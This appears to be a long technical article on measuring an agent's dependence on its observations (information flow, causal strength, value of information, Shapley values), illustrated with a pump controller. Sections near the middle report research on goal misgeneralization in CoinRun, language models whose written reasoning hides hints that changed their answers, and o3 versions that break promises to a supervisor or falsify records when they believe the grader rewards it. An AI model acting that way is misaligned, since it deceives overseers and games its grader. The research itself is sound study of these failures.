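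*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) rejects the average effect as a general measure of causal strength because of cases like this. If the engineer makes the comparison separately for each gauge reading, the effect reappears, and the dependence on the light is 1 for both readings.

An average effect above zero still doesn't determine how many individual cases would change. The tank has an average effect of 0.8 on the setting. If the gauge's faults flip its reading, filling a low tank changes the reading, and therefore the setting, every morning, faulty or not. If the gauge instead ignores the tank on 20% of mornings and shows a random reading, it is still right 90% of the time, but filling the tank changes the setting on only 80% of mornings.

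No experiment on the tank alone can tell these two gauges apart, because each morning happens only once, with the tank either low or high. The average effect implies that the setting changes on at least 80% of mornings. The definition behind response incentives avoids averaging by comparing the same day with and without the intervention, but this requires a model of the background causes. The comparison is easier with software, because an experimenter can run a program twice with the same random numbers, changing one input between runs.

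### Information flow

To find out where a river's water goes, hydrologists add a dye and look for it downstream. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, start from the same idea. They want a measure in bits, like mutual information, that counts only what one variable passes to another. Their *information flow*, which they published in a journal in 2008, is the mutual information in an imagined experiment:

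1. Note how often each value of the observation normally occurs.
2. Each day, draw a value at random with those frequencies, and set the observation to it regardless of everything else.
3. Calculate the mutual information between the values set and the actions that follow.

In symbols,

flow(O → A) = Σₒ P(o) Σₐ P(a | do(o)) log₂ [ P(a | do(o)) / Q(a) ]

where Q(a) is the overall probability of action a in the experiment. For the pump, the flow to the decision is 1 bit from the gauge, 0 from the display, 0.53 from the tank and 0.08 from the alarm. Only the display's figure differs from its mutual information, because only the display owes its correlation with the decision to a common cause. When there is no common cause or reverse influence, the two measures agree and nobody has to run the experiment. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020), for example, proves that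 they coincide in the graph it uses to explain a trained classifier's output.

Ay and Polani also define a flow with other variables held fixed by intervention. According to *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008), isolating a direct flow this way requires fixing all the other sources, or at least enough of them to block every indirect path. If the engineer fixes the pump's display, the flow from gauge to setting is still 1 bit. The conditional mutual information between gauge and setting given the display is 0, but fixing the display, unlike seeing it, gives no information about the gauge.

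One of Ay and Polani's examples, adapted to the pump, shows how much this figure depends on behaviour that doesn't appear in the log. Suppose a controller follows the gauge when it agrees with the display, and otherwise chooses a setting by coin toss. The gauge and display always agree in the log, so the log is the same as before. With the display fixed at low, a low gauge reading always produces the low setting, while a high one produces either setting with equal probability. The flow from the gauge falls from 1 bit to 0.31 bits.

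In another of their examples, two devices switch between 0 and 1, always in opposite states. In one version each device copies the other's last state, and in the other each inverts its own. An observer would see the same alternating sequence either way. Transfer entropy, which is closely related to directed information, is zero in both versions, whereas the information flow is 1 bit if the devices copy each other and zero if each inverts its own state.

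Information flow can also distinguish the two controllers of the alternating tank, which both had zero plasticity. If a coin toss decides which level comes first, the flow is 1 bit a day for the controller that reads its gauge and zero for the one that blindly alternates. If the schedule is fixed, the gauge has only one possible reading on any given morning, and the experiment never sets any other value in step 2, so the flow is zero for both controllers. Interventional dependence is still 1 for the controller that reads its gauge, because that measure compares the two readings however unlikely one of them is.

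A more basic objection is that an intervention disturbs the system. According to *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020), it is therefore unclear how well information flow describes the system when nobody interferes. This matters less to an engineer who wants to know which instrument the controller reads, since finding out requires disturbing something anyway. It matters more to someone who wants to know how much information passed along a wire during a past, undisturbed run. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) adds that it is hard to say which precise causal question a flow in bits answers. Interventional dependence has a clearer causal meaning. A value of 0.8 for the tank means that filling it raises the probability of the high setting by 80 percentage points.

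### The strength of a causal arrow

Suppose a bell in the pump room rings whenever the gauge and the display disagree. The display always matches the gauge, so the bell never rings. The bell depends on the display, but the information flow from display to bell is zero. If the engineer sets the display at random, the bell rings on half of all days whether she sets it to low or high. Holding the gauge fixed still gives zero, because the formula then sets the display only to values it would normally take at that gauge reading, and there is only one.

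Janzing and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue against information flow, and propose a measure that starts from the arrow instead of the variable. They treat an arrow as a wire. They cut it and feed the loose end with random values, drawn with the sender's usual frequencies but independent of everything else. The strength of the arrow from X to Y is how much this changes the joint distribution of the whole system:

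strength = Σ P(x,y,z) log₂ [ P(y | x,z) / Σₓ′ P(x′) P(y | x′,z) ]

Here z stands for the other direct causes of Y. The sum is a *relative entropy*, the average extra surprise, in bits, for someone who expects the cut system but observes the intact one. The bell is always silent when the display's wire is intact, but on only half of all days when the wire is cut. The extra surprise of silence, and so the strength of the arrow, is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

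The paper compares cutting the arrow to handing out the same number of vaccine doses at random. Normally, people choose whether to take the vaccine, and older people, for whom it works less well, choose it more often.

When an effect has only one direct cause, as with the gauge and the alarm, the strength of the arrow equals the mutual information between cause and effect. The fault light's arrow has a strength of 0.469 bits, although the light's average effect and unconditional information flow are both zero. One can estimate these strengths for a program by shuffling one instrument's readings between days, keeping each day's other inputs unchanged, and running the program again.

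Janzing and colleagues also object to using transfer entropy and directed information to measure causal strength, because both condition on the receiver's past.

| Chance of a copying error | Strength of the arrow (bits) | Transfer entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

As copying becomes more reliable, the receiver's history predicts its next state almost as well as the sender does. Transfer entropy therefore falls towards zero as the sender's influence becomes complete.

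Cutting one wire at a time can still miss an influence. If a device receives three exact copies of a signal and follows the majority, cutting any one wire has no effect because the other two still form a majority. Each wire therefore has a measured strength of zero, although cutting all three together gives a strength of 1 bit.

*Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) discusses another measure, how much intervening on the cause reduces the entropy of the effect. For the bell this is −1 bit, because setting the display at random makes a predictable bell unpredictable. The negative value correctly indicates that controlling the display would make the bell harder to predict, though it is odd for a measure of influence.

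### Which values, and how often

Philosophers of science say that a cause is *specific* to the extent that different values of it produce different effects. A dimmer with eight brightness levels is more specific than an on-off switch. *Measuring causal specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) proposes measuring this as the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the resulting effect. If all settings are equally likely, the dimmer scores 3 bits and the switch 1 bit. Griffiths and colleagues point out that specificity is not well defined until we specify how likely each setting is.

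The pump example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose an engineer turns on the alarm, or sets the tank to low, on a chosen fraction of days.

| Fraction of days | Alarm to pump (bits) | Tank to setting (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.53 |

The controller's policy is the same in every row, and interventional dependence stays at 1 for the alarm and 0.8 for the tank. At their natural frequencies, 1% for the alarm and 50% for the tank, the tank has far more influence. If the engineer sets both frequencies to 50%, the alarm has more influence.

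Janzing and colleagues describe this as a choice between factual and potential influence. Mutual information at the usual frequencies measures how much the changes that actually occur affect the outcome. The maximum over all possible frequencies, called the *channel capacity*, measures the strongest influence the mechanism could transmit. They prefer the usual frequencies, partly because sparse data provide little information about rare inputs. For a flood alarm, potential influence seems more useful, since the alarm is meant to detect rare events such as a burst pipe.

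When an observation has only two values, interventional dependence doesn't depend on how often each occurs, but when it has more, the result depends on which values we compare. Suppose the gauge shows a number from 0 to 100, and the controller chooses the high setting at 50 or above. Moving the reading from 10 to 40 doesn't change the setting, while moving it from 45 to 55 has an effect of 1. If we pick two readings at random from the whole scale, they fall on opposite sides of 50 half the time, so the average effect is 0.5. If the level in practice stays between 60 and 90 and we pick both readings from that range, the average is zero. An experimenter who reports only one of these figures should say which comparison she made.

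### Inputs the agent would never meet

Some interventions produce combinations that never occur otherwise, such as a low gauge reading together with a high display. The controllers in the earlier table differ only in how they respond to such combinations. As Janzing and colleagues acknowledge, even someone who knows the causal graph can't learn those responses by watching. Their formula assumes the responses are known.

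Such inputs are worth testing if they might occur. A display can break, and the controller that follows it will then make mistakes that the other controllers won't. But the response to a strange input can also mislead us about ordinary behaviour. Suppose a controller has a safety check that shuts the system down whenever its instruments disagree. An engineer sends it a false high reading from the gauge while the display shows low, and it shuts down. She measures an interventional dependence of 1, but the controller was responding to the disagreement, so she learns little about how it normally uses the gauge. She would have learned that by turning the needle and letting the display follow.

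An artificial agent may also respond to signs that it is being tested. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searches for artificial scenarios in which a model misbehaves. To judge how much each result matters, the company asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would act the same way outside a test.

### Moving the coin

These problems all arise in experiments on trained systems. An early experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. "Go to the coin" and "go right" produced the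 same behaviour on these levels, just as following the gauge and following the display do for the pump.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent could still avoid the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Counting collected coins measures dependence only roughly, because an agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it would have. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava, which would bring it past more coins. The extra coins are therefore weak evidence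 that the coin influenced the agent's actions.

Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't following it, but the agent might have been heading for the end wall or simply moving right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, so it was moving right.

The agent's training method also produces a *critic*, a component that predicts future reward from the current image. The researchers compared the critic's predictions for images with and without a coin and found no significant difference. The critic predicted the most reward when the character stood just left of the end wall. Two parts of the trained system therefore depended on different features, and neither depended much on the coin.

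In another test, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Tests like this can only distinguish between explanations that the experimenter has thought of.

The failure was also easy to prevent. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the training coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level. The correlation in the original training levels had let the agent succeed without learning to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

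### Hints and stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an experimenter can compare what changed an answer with the reasons the model gave. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave two such models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one of the options. They used six kinds of hint, including a suggested answer from the user, a visual pattern and an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

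Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied with the kind of hint and was only 35.5% for consistency hints. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

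This design detects changes in individual answers, which an average could hide. If the hints point to A, B, C and D equally often, the overall share of each letter might stay the same even if every answer follows its hint. The comparison assumes that a second run without the hint would give the original answer again. Young made this more likely by fixing the random seed and turning off random sampling. An unchanged answer is less informative because the hint may have pointed to an option the model would have chosen anyway.

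The acknowledgement rate does not measure dependence. A model that rarely follows hints could have a low rate, and a model that follows every hint and admits it would have a rate of 100%. The rate also depends on how researchers judge the text. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. The keyword counts don't establish this, because a hint can appear in a model's reasoning without being identified as the reason for its answer. The experiments do establish that stated reasons are an incomplete record of what an answer depends on, since an overseer who read only the reasoning would have missed many influences that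 comparing the answers revealed.

### Changing what a model believes

An experimenter can add or remove a hint directly because it is part of the prompt, but a model's beliefs are harder to set. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its *grader* rewards. They call this dependence *reward-seeking*. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs, for example during training. Reward-seeking is hard to observe in ordinary use, because a model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

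To teach the model a claim about what the grader rewards, the researchers trained it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that treat the claim as true. The documents never show a model acting on the claim, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them. Telling the model the claim directly doesn't work well, because the model may not treat it as true, or may recognise a test and respond the way the tester seems to want.

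Early trials that changed only one belief gave misleading results. A model taught that EU law favoured a certain coding style sometimes inferred that OpenAI's leadership favoured it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers one style and users prefer the other, and the second copy learned the reverse. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference has more influence.

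One experiment tested two saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One copy of each version had learned that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse.

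| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Interventional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 0.78 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify records, also found a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version. In 14 coding tests, the average influence of the grader's preferences grew during training, while comparisons between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was uneven, and some tests gave mixed evidence for it.

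The last column measures the effect of swapping both preferences at once, so it reflects the grader's influence relative to the leadership's. A model that cared about neither would score zero, and so could a model that cared about both equally. The documents also made both copies of the early version break their promise much less often than that version had before the extra training, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general. The difference between two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

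To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible, but a failure of the method would be hard to rule out.

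Better evidence comes from models that learned to cheat on programming tests when another organisation, Redwood Research, trained them. On one coding-style choice, the grader's average influence was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. This matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had picked up the cheating less strongly.

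The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. A large gap is good evidence that the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but a small gap is ambiguous. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and models could often recall an implanted belief when asked but fail to use it in a task. On a new model, a result near zero might mean only that the intervention failed to change the belief.

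## Where the measures disagree, and how to divide dependence among observations

Experimenting on an agent can give a different answer from reading its log, and both can differ from calculating what an observation is worth. All three kinds of disagreement occur in the pump controller.

| Observation | Mutual information with the decision (bits) | Interventional dependence | Value on its own | Value once the other observations are available |
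|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Display | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Alarm, L = 2 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Alarm, L = 50,000 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Alarm that never lights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The display shares a full bit of information with the setting only because it copies the gauge. The controller doesn't read the display, and an ideal controller would need only one of the two.

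An engineer could therefore remove either instrument from an ideal controller without lowering its score. But the actual controller depends on the gauge. If she removed it and the controller chose by coin toss instead, its score would drop from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the display still showed all the information it needed.

The alarm's mutual information is low only because pipes seldom burst, and the rarity of bursts doesn't affect its interventional dependence. Neither figure changes with L, because neither calculation uses the utilities. If the alarm cost 0.05 a day to maintain, it would be worth keeping in the building where L is 50,000 but not in the one where L is 2, and you couldn't tell this from the controller's behaviour.

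### An alarm that never lights

Suppose the building gets new pipes that never burst, so the alarm never lights and the controller runs the pump every day. The controller's decision has no entropy, so its mutual information with any observation is zero. The alarm's value is also zero, because an ideal controller would run the pump every day without it. But if someone presses the alarm's test button, the pump still stops, so the interventional dependence is still 1.

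In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the controller's policy responds to the alarm, but the alarm has no response incentive, since a controller with no connection to the alarm would also be optimal. The two controllers would produce the same log and the same score for as long as the pipes held, so only pressing the test button would tell them apart.

An alarm can also stay dark because its wire has snapped. Pipes still burst on 1% of days, but an observation with only one possible value carries no information, so the mutual information and the value are again zero. Abel and colleagues' plasticity is also zero, as it is in a deterministic environment. A working alarm would still be worth up to 0.99.

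An analyst should be sure that an alarm will never light before dismissing it because it hasn't lit so far. If the chance of a burst pipe is one in a million each day and L is 50,000, the alarm is worth 0.05 a day, more than twice its value in the building with a 1% chance and an L of 2. Yet its mutual information with the decision is only about 0.00002 bits, which is too little to detect in any realistic log.

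### Observations that matter only together

The gauge and the display can replace each other. Other observations are useless until the agent has both.

Suppose a building has two tanks joined by a transfer pump. Each tank is low or high with equal probability, independently of the other, and has a perfectly accurate sensor. The pump should run when the levels differ and stay off when they match, so the right choice is the *exclusive-or* of the two readings. The controller scores 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one.

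When a controller sees only one sensor, the other tank is still equally likely to match or not, so the controller scores 0.5, the same as with no sensors. With both sensors, it scores 1.

| | Gauge and display | Two tank sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one alone | 0.4 | 0 |
| Value of one when the other is available | 0 | 0.5 |
| Value of both | 0.4 | 0.5 |

For a controller that always chooses correctly, each sensor alone has no mutual information with the decision, but it has 1 bit given the other sensor. The interventional dependence on a single sensor is also zero, because the pump runs half the time whichever reading an engineer sets. Yet on any particular day, flipping either sensor's reading alone always flips the decision. This effect appears in the average only if the engineer holds the other sensor fixed, which gives a dependence of 1.

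Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call signals *substitutes* if each is worth less when the agent has more of the others, and *complements* if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the sky are substitutes. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is likely when they are close, and it is hard to judge how close they are from only one of them.

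Two signals can be both substitutes and complements. Suppose two instruments each show the same fair bit and a different tank sensor's reading. The agent earns one point for guessing the bit and another for controlling the transfer pump correctly. The first instrument adds 0.5 points, all from the bit, and the second adds 0.5, all from the pump, so their values add up exactly as they would for two unrelated instruments. Chen and Waggoner use a pair like this to show that a small change in the points for either task can make the instruments substitutes or complements overall.

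Whether observations are substitutes or complements affects how hard it is to choose among them. If a buyer with a limited budget is choosing among sensors that are substitutes, fast algorithms guarantee about 63% of the best attainable value. Chen and Waggoner prove that if the sensors may be complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of that value without evaluating exponentially many combinations. A buyer who tested the tank sensors one at a time, for example, would reject both.

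*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes a similar problem in combining forecasts. If two experts forecast the exclusive-or of two random bits and each sees only one bit, both always forecast a probability of one half, so someone who hears only their forecasts learns nothing. Under a condition that makes the experts' signals substitutes, averaging their two forecasts achieves at least 70% of the improvement in accuracy that knowing both signals would give. Picking one expert at random guarantees only 50%, but under a weaker version of the condition.

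### Shapley values

When observations overlap or depend on each other, their separate values don't add up to the value of the set. The gauge and the display are each worth 0.4, but together they are still worth only 0.4. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total, originally for players who earn a joint payoff.

Imagine that the agent gains its observations one at a time, in a random order. Each observation gets credit for the amount it adds when it arrives, and its *Shapley value* is the average of that credit over all possible orders. For n observations, with v(C) as the value of having the set C,

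share of i = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where the sum covers every set C that doesn't contain i, and |C| is the number of observations in C.

Whichever of the gauge and the display arrives first adds 0.4, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 0.2. For the tank sensors, whichever arrives first adds nothing and the other adds 0.5, so each gets 0.25.

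Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If a game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in those games.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament of 100 in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can form a majority and none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third, even though the third party has far fewer seats.

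A share doesn't show what the agent would lose without the observation. An ideal controller would lose nothing if its display failed and 0.5 if a tank sensor failed, although the two have almost equal shares. The display gets credit because it would be useful to a controller with no gauge, even though the graphical test deletes it from the diagram. If the display miscopied one reading in five, it would add 0.24 alone and nothing alongside the gauge, and would still get a share of 0.12.

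Shares also depend on how many copies there are. If someone installs a second exact display, the gauge's share falls from 0.2 to 0.13, though neither the gauge nor the controller has changed.

### Credit for an agent's own behaviour

These shares divide what an ideal agent could gain. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) applies the same rule to the performance of a particular agent, which may be far from ideal. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for the results of its actions. The paper's method measures how much each observation contributes to the reward that the trained agent collects.

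This requires specifying how the agent would act if some of its observations were hidden. The method averages the agent's action probabilities over all the situations the agent normally meets that match the observations it can still see. It then calculates the expected reward for each set of visible observations and divides the total among the observations using Shapley's rule.

In a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and two mines, this method gave one opened square by far the largest share of the dependence. That square turned out to be the only one that determined where the second mine was.

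Shares can also be negative. In a game where a taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver her, seeing the destination before the pick-up reduced performance, because an agent that saw the destination but not the passenger tended to drive towards it. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the method averages the agent's old policy instead of letting the agent work out the best policy for what it can still see.

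The 2025 paper separates credit for behaviour from credit for results. In its example, a self-driving car follows road signs that show the direction and distance to its destination. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. With the sign hidden, the car would turn each way half the time. At the first junction, the sign raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, and direction and distance each get half the credit for that rise, or 0.25. They get no credit for the car's reward there, because the left turn leads to an equally short route. At the second junction, a wrong turn ends the trip, so direction and distance share the credit for the reward.

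The car uses only the direction, but the distance gets equal credit because either one is enough to identify the junction, and averaging gives the same result whichever one the car uses. The same happens with the pump. If the gauge is hidden, every normal day that matches a low display also has a low gauge, so the averaged policy chooses the low setting. The gauge and the display get 0.2 each, although the controller never reads the display.

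Another way to hide an observation is to replace it with a reading from a randomly chosen day. Hiding the gauge this way makes the controller follow a random reading and score 0.5, whatever the display shows. The gauge then gets the full 0.4 and the display gets nothing. Replacing the reading amounts to intervening on the hidden instrument, so it identifies the instrument that the controller reads.

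Beechey and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but mainly use the first method. They object that random replacement creates combinations that never occur, such as a low gauge with a high display, and that an agent's response to an impossible situation may be meaningless. They add that trained networks tend to use all their inputs to some extent, so completely unused inputs are rare. These objections are reasonable if the aim is to describe ordinary behaviour, but only an abnormal combination can show which of two perfect copies the agent reads. Beechey and colleagues also warn that their shares don't reveal causal mechanisms.

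Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the number of sets doubles with each observation. *BXRL* (2026), which extends the method from reward to other measures of an agent's behaviour, puts the practical limit at about 20 observed features (which it calls state features), or roughly a million sets.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the shares instead. On a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged reliably on versions with up to 36 features, but they could not check those estimates against exact shares, which would have required evaluating about 69 billion sets of features for each explanation.

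### How information limits value

Mutual information does not determine value, but it does put a ceiling on it. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and depend only on the action and the state S. Then, with mutual information in nats,

value of O ≤ √( I(S;O) / 2 )

The information here is between the observation and the *state*, such as the gauge and the water level, not between the observation and the action. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves the bound for algorithms that choose which calculation to run next, where each result serves as an observation.

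Let p be the agent's beliefs about the state before it sees the observation o, and pₒ its beliefs afterward. The proof uses the total variation distance between p and pₒ, which has the same formula as interventional dependence but is applied to beliefs instead of actions.

1. Take the action that is best after seeing o. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, its expected utility under pₒ can exceed its expected utility under p by at most the distance between pₒ and p.
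2. Under p, this action is no better than the best action without looking. Seeing o therefore raises the best expected utility by at most the same distance.
3. A result called Pinsker's inequality says that the distance is at most √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy of pₒ from p, in nats.
4. Average over everything the agent might see. The average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, and the average of D is the mutual information I(S;O).

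The gauge has 0.531 bits (0.368 nats) of mutual information with the water level. The bound is therefore √0.184 ≈ 0.43, while the gauge's value is 0.40. Either reading moves the controller's beliefs by a distance of exactly 0.4, so the whole gap between the bound and the value comes from Pinsker's inequality.

*Predicting the ancestral character changes in a tree* (2013) contains an earlier version of the bound, for inferring an ancestor's traits from those of its living descendants. The chance of guessing correctly is at most the chance that the best blind guess is correct, plus the same square root. For the gauge, this upper bound is 0.93, and the true accuracy is 0.9.

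The bound grows in proportion to the range of utilities, so low information guarantees low value only when that range is limited. The alarm has 0.056 nats of mutual information with the state of the pipes, which gives a bound of 0.17 when utilities range from 0 to 1. With L = 50,000, the bound rises to about 8,400, which is far too loose to show that the alarm is worth only 0.99.

The information must also cover everything that affects utility. Suppose a correct pump setting is worth 1 at one water level and 0.2 at the other, and which level is worth more changes randomly from day to day. A controller with no gauge sees a notice that shows which level is worth more today. The notice gives no information about the water level or about which setting is correct, but choosing the setting for the more valuable level raises the expected score from 0.3 to 0.5. The bound still holds if the state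 includes which level is worth more that day, since the notice gives one full bit of information about that.

A similar bound applies to an agent's own policy. If the action depends on the state only through the observations, it shares no more information with the state than with those observations. The policy therefore beats the best fixed action by at most √(I(O;A)/2), where O is all the observations together and A is the action. If an agent's logged observations and actions have almost no mutual information, the agent gains very little from the observations, again provided that the stakes are limited.

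There is no bound in the other direction. Suppose an agent must guess two independent bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the penalty for a wrong guess is 0.01. The second is 1 with probability 0.1, and the penalty for a wrong guess is 1. Learning the first gives 1 bit of information and lowers the expected penalty by 0.005, while learning the second gives 0.47 bits and lowers it by 0.1. Tuisov uses this construction to prove that choosing the most informative observation can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value.

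Expected utility and mutual information can conflict within a single instrument, as well as between two instruments such as the original and cautious gauges. Bertschinger and colleagues show that adjusting a noisy signal can raise expected utility while lowering mutual information.

Information and value are equal in one kind of problem. Suppose that instead of choosing a setting, the controller announces a probability for each water level, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Its best expected score is −1 bit without the gauge and −0.469 bits with it. The gauge is therefore worth 0.531 bits, which is also its mutual information with the water level. Tuisov proves that this equality holds for any observation under logarithmic scoring. There is no general reason for mutual information to match an observation's value to someone who has to run a pump.

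### Choosing a measure

An engineer deciding whether to buy or remove an instrument needs its value of information, given the other instruments that will be in place. That value assumes she will redesign the controller to make the best use of the instruments she ends up with. If the controller will keep its current policy, she should compare that policy's score with and without the instrument. At the design stage, before she has any probabilities, a causal influence diagram can show her which instruments could never help.

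To find out what a finished controller responds to, an analyst needs to intervene on its instruments, separately and together. If she has only a log, she can use conditional mutual information, or directed information when decisions affect later readings, but neither can show which of two instruments with matching readings the controller uses.

Shapley values work well when she has to divide one total among several instruments, for example to report how much each contributed to a controller's performance. They are a poor guide to which instrument to disconnect, because a spare copy and an irreplaceable sensor can have nearly the same share.

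## What dependence on observations says about goal-directedness

People often explain what a system does by naming a goal. An engineer might say that a pump controller follows its gauge because it is trying to match the setting to the water level. Whether she is right matters when something changes, because a controller with that goal should look for another way to reach it, while one that merely follows the gauge would carry on as before.

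Dependence on observations seems to be evidence that an agent has a goal, because an agent can't reliably reach most goals without checking the state of its environment. The strength of this evidence varies with the kind of dependence.

### What performance reveals about information

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, asked how much information a controller needs in order to make a system's state more predictable. They measure its success by the *entropy reduction*, which is the entropy of the state before the controller acts minus the entropy afterwards. They compare controllers that use information about the state with *blind* ones, whose actions are independent of it. Their theorem is

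entropy reduction ≤ best blind reduction + I(X;A)

Here X is the initial state and A is the action. The best blind reduction is the largest reduction any blind controller could achieve with the same actions, from any starting distribution of states.

One of their examples applies to the pump with a small change. Suppose a new pump has two settings, "hold", which leaves the water level alone, and "swap", which fills a low tank and drains a high one. The tank starts low or high with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. A blind controller can't reduce this, because each setting only keeps or exchanges the two levels. A controller that swaps whenever its gauge reads low leaves the tank high on 90% of mornings, because the gauge is right that often. The entropy falls to 0.469 bits. This reduction of 0.531 bits equals the mutual information between the tank's starting level and the action,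 so the theorem's limit can't be lowered in general.

The proof treats a controller that can see as a collection of blind ones.

1. Take all the days on which the controller chooses a particular action. On those days it does the same as a blind controller that always chooses that action, so it reduces the entropy by at most the best blind reduction.
2. Average over the actions. Once the action is known, the final state has an entropy of at least H(X|A) minus the best blind reduction.
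3. Without knowing the action, the final entropy is at least as high. The total reduction is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|A), which is the mutual information, plus the best blind reduction.

*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, illustrates it with a guessing game. A computer picks a string of five bits at random, and a player submits her own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. If she sees the first few bits of the computer's string, she copies them and fills in the rest with ones.

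| Bits the player sees | Entropy of the output | Entropy reduction | Theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The best blind reduction in this game is 1 bit. A blind player achieves it if the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, and she always submits 11111.

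An observer can also use the theorem to infer from the results the least information that the player's choices must carry about the computer's string. If the entropy falls by 2.17 bits, the choices carry at least 1.17 bits. The true figure is 4 bits, and the observer can get a closer estimate by changing the starting conditions. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player reduces the entropy from 4 bits to zero, which takes at least 3 bits of information.

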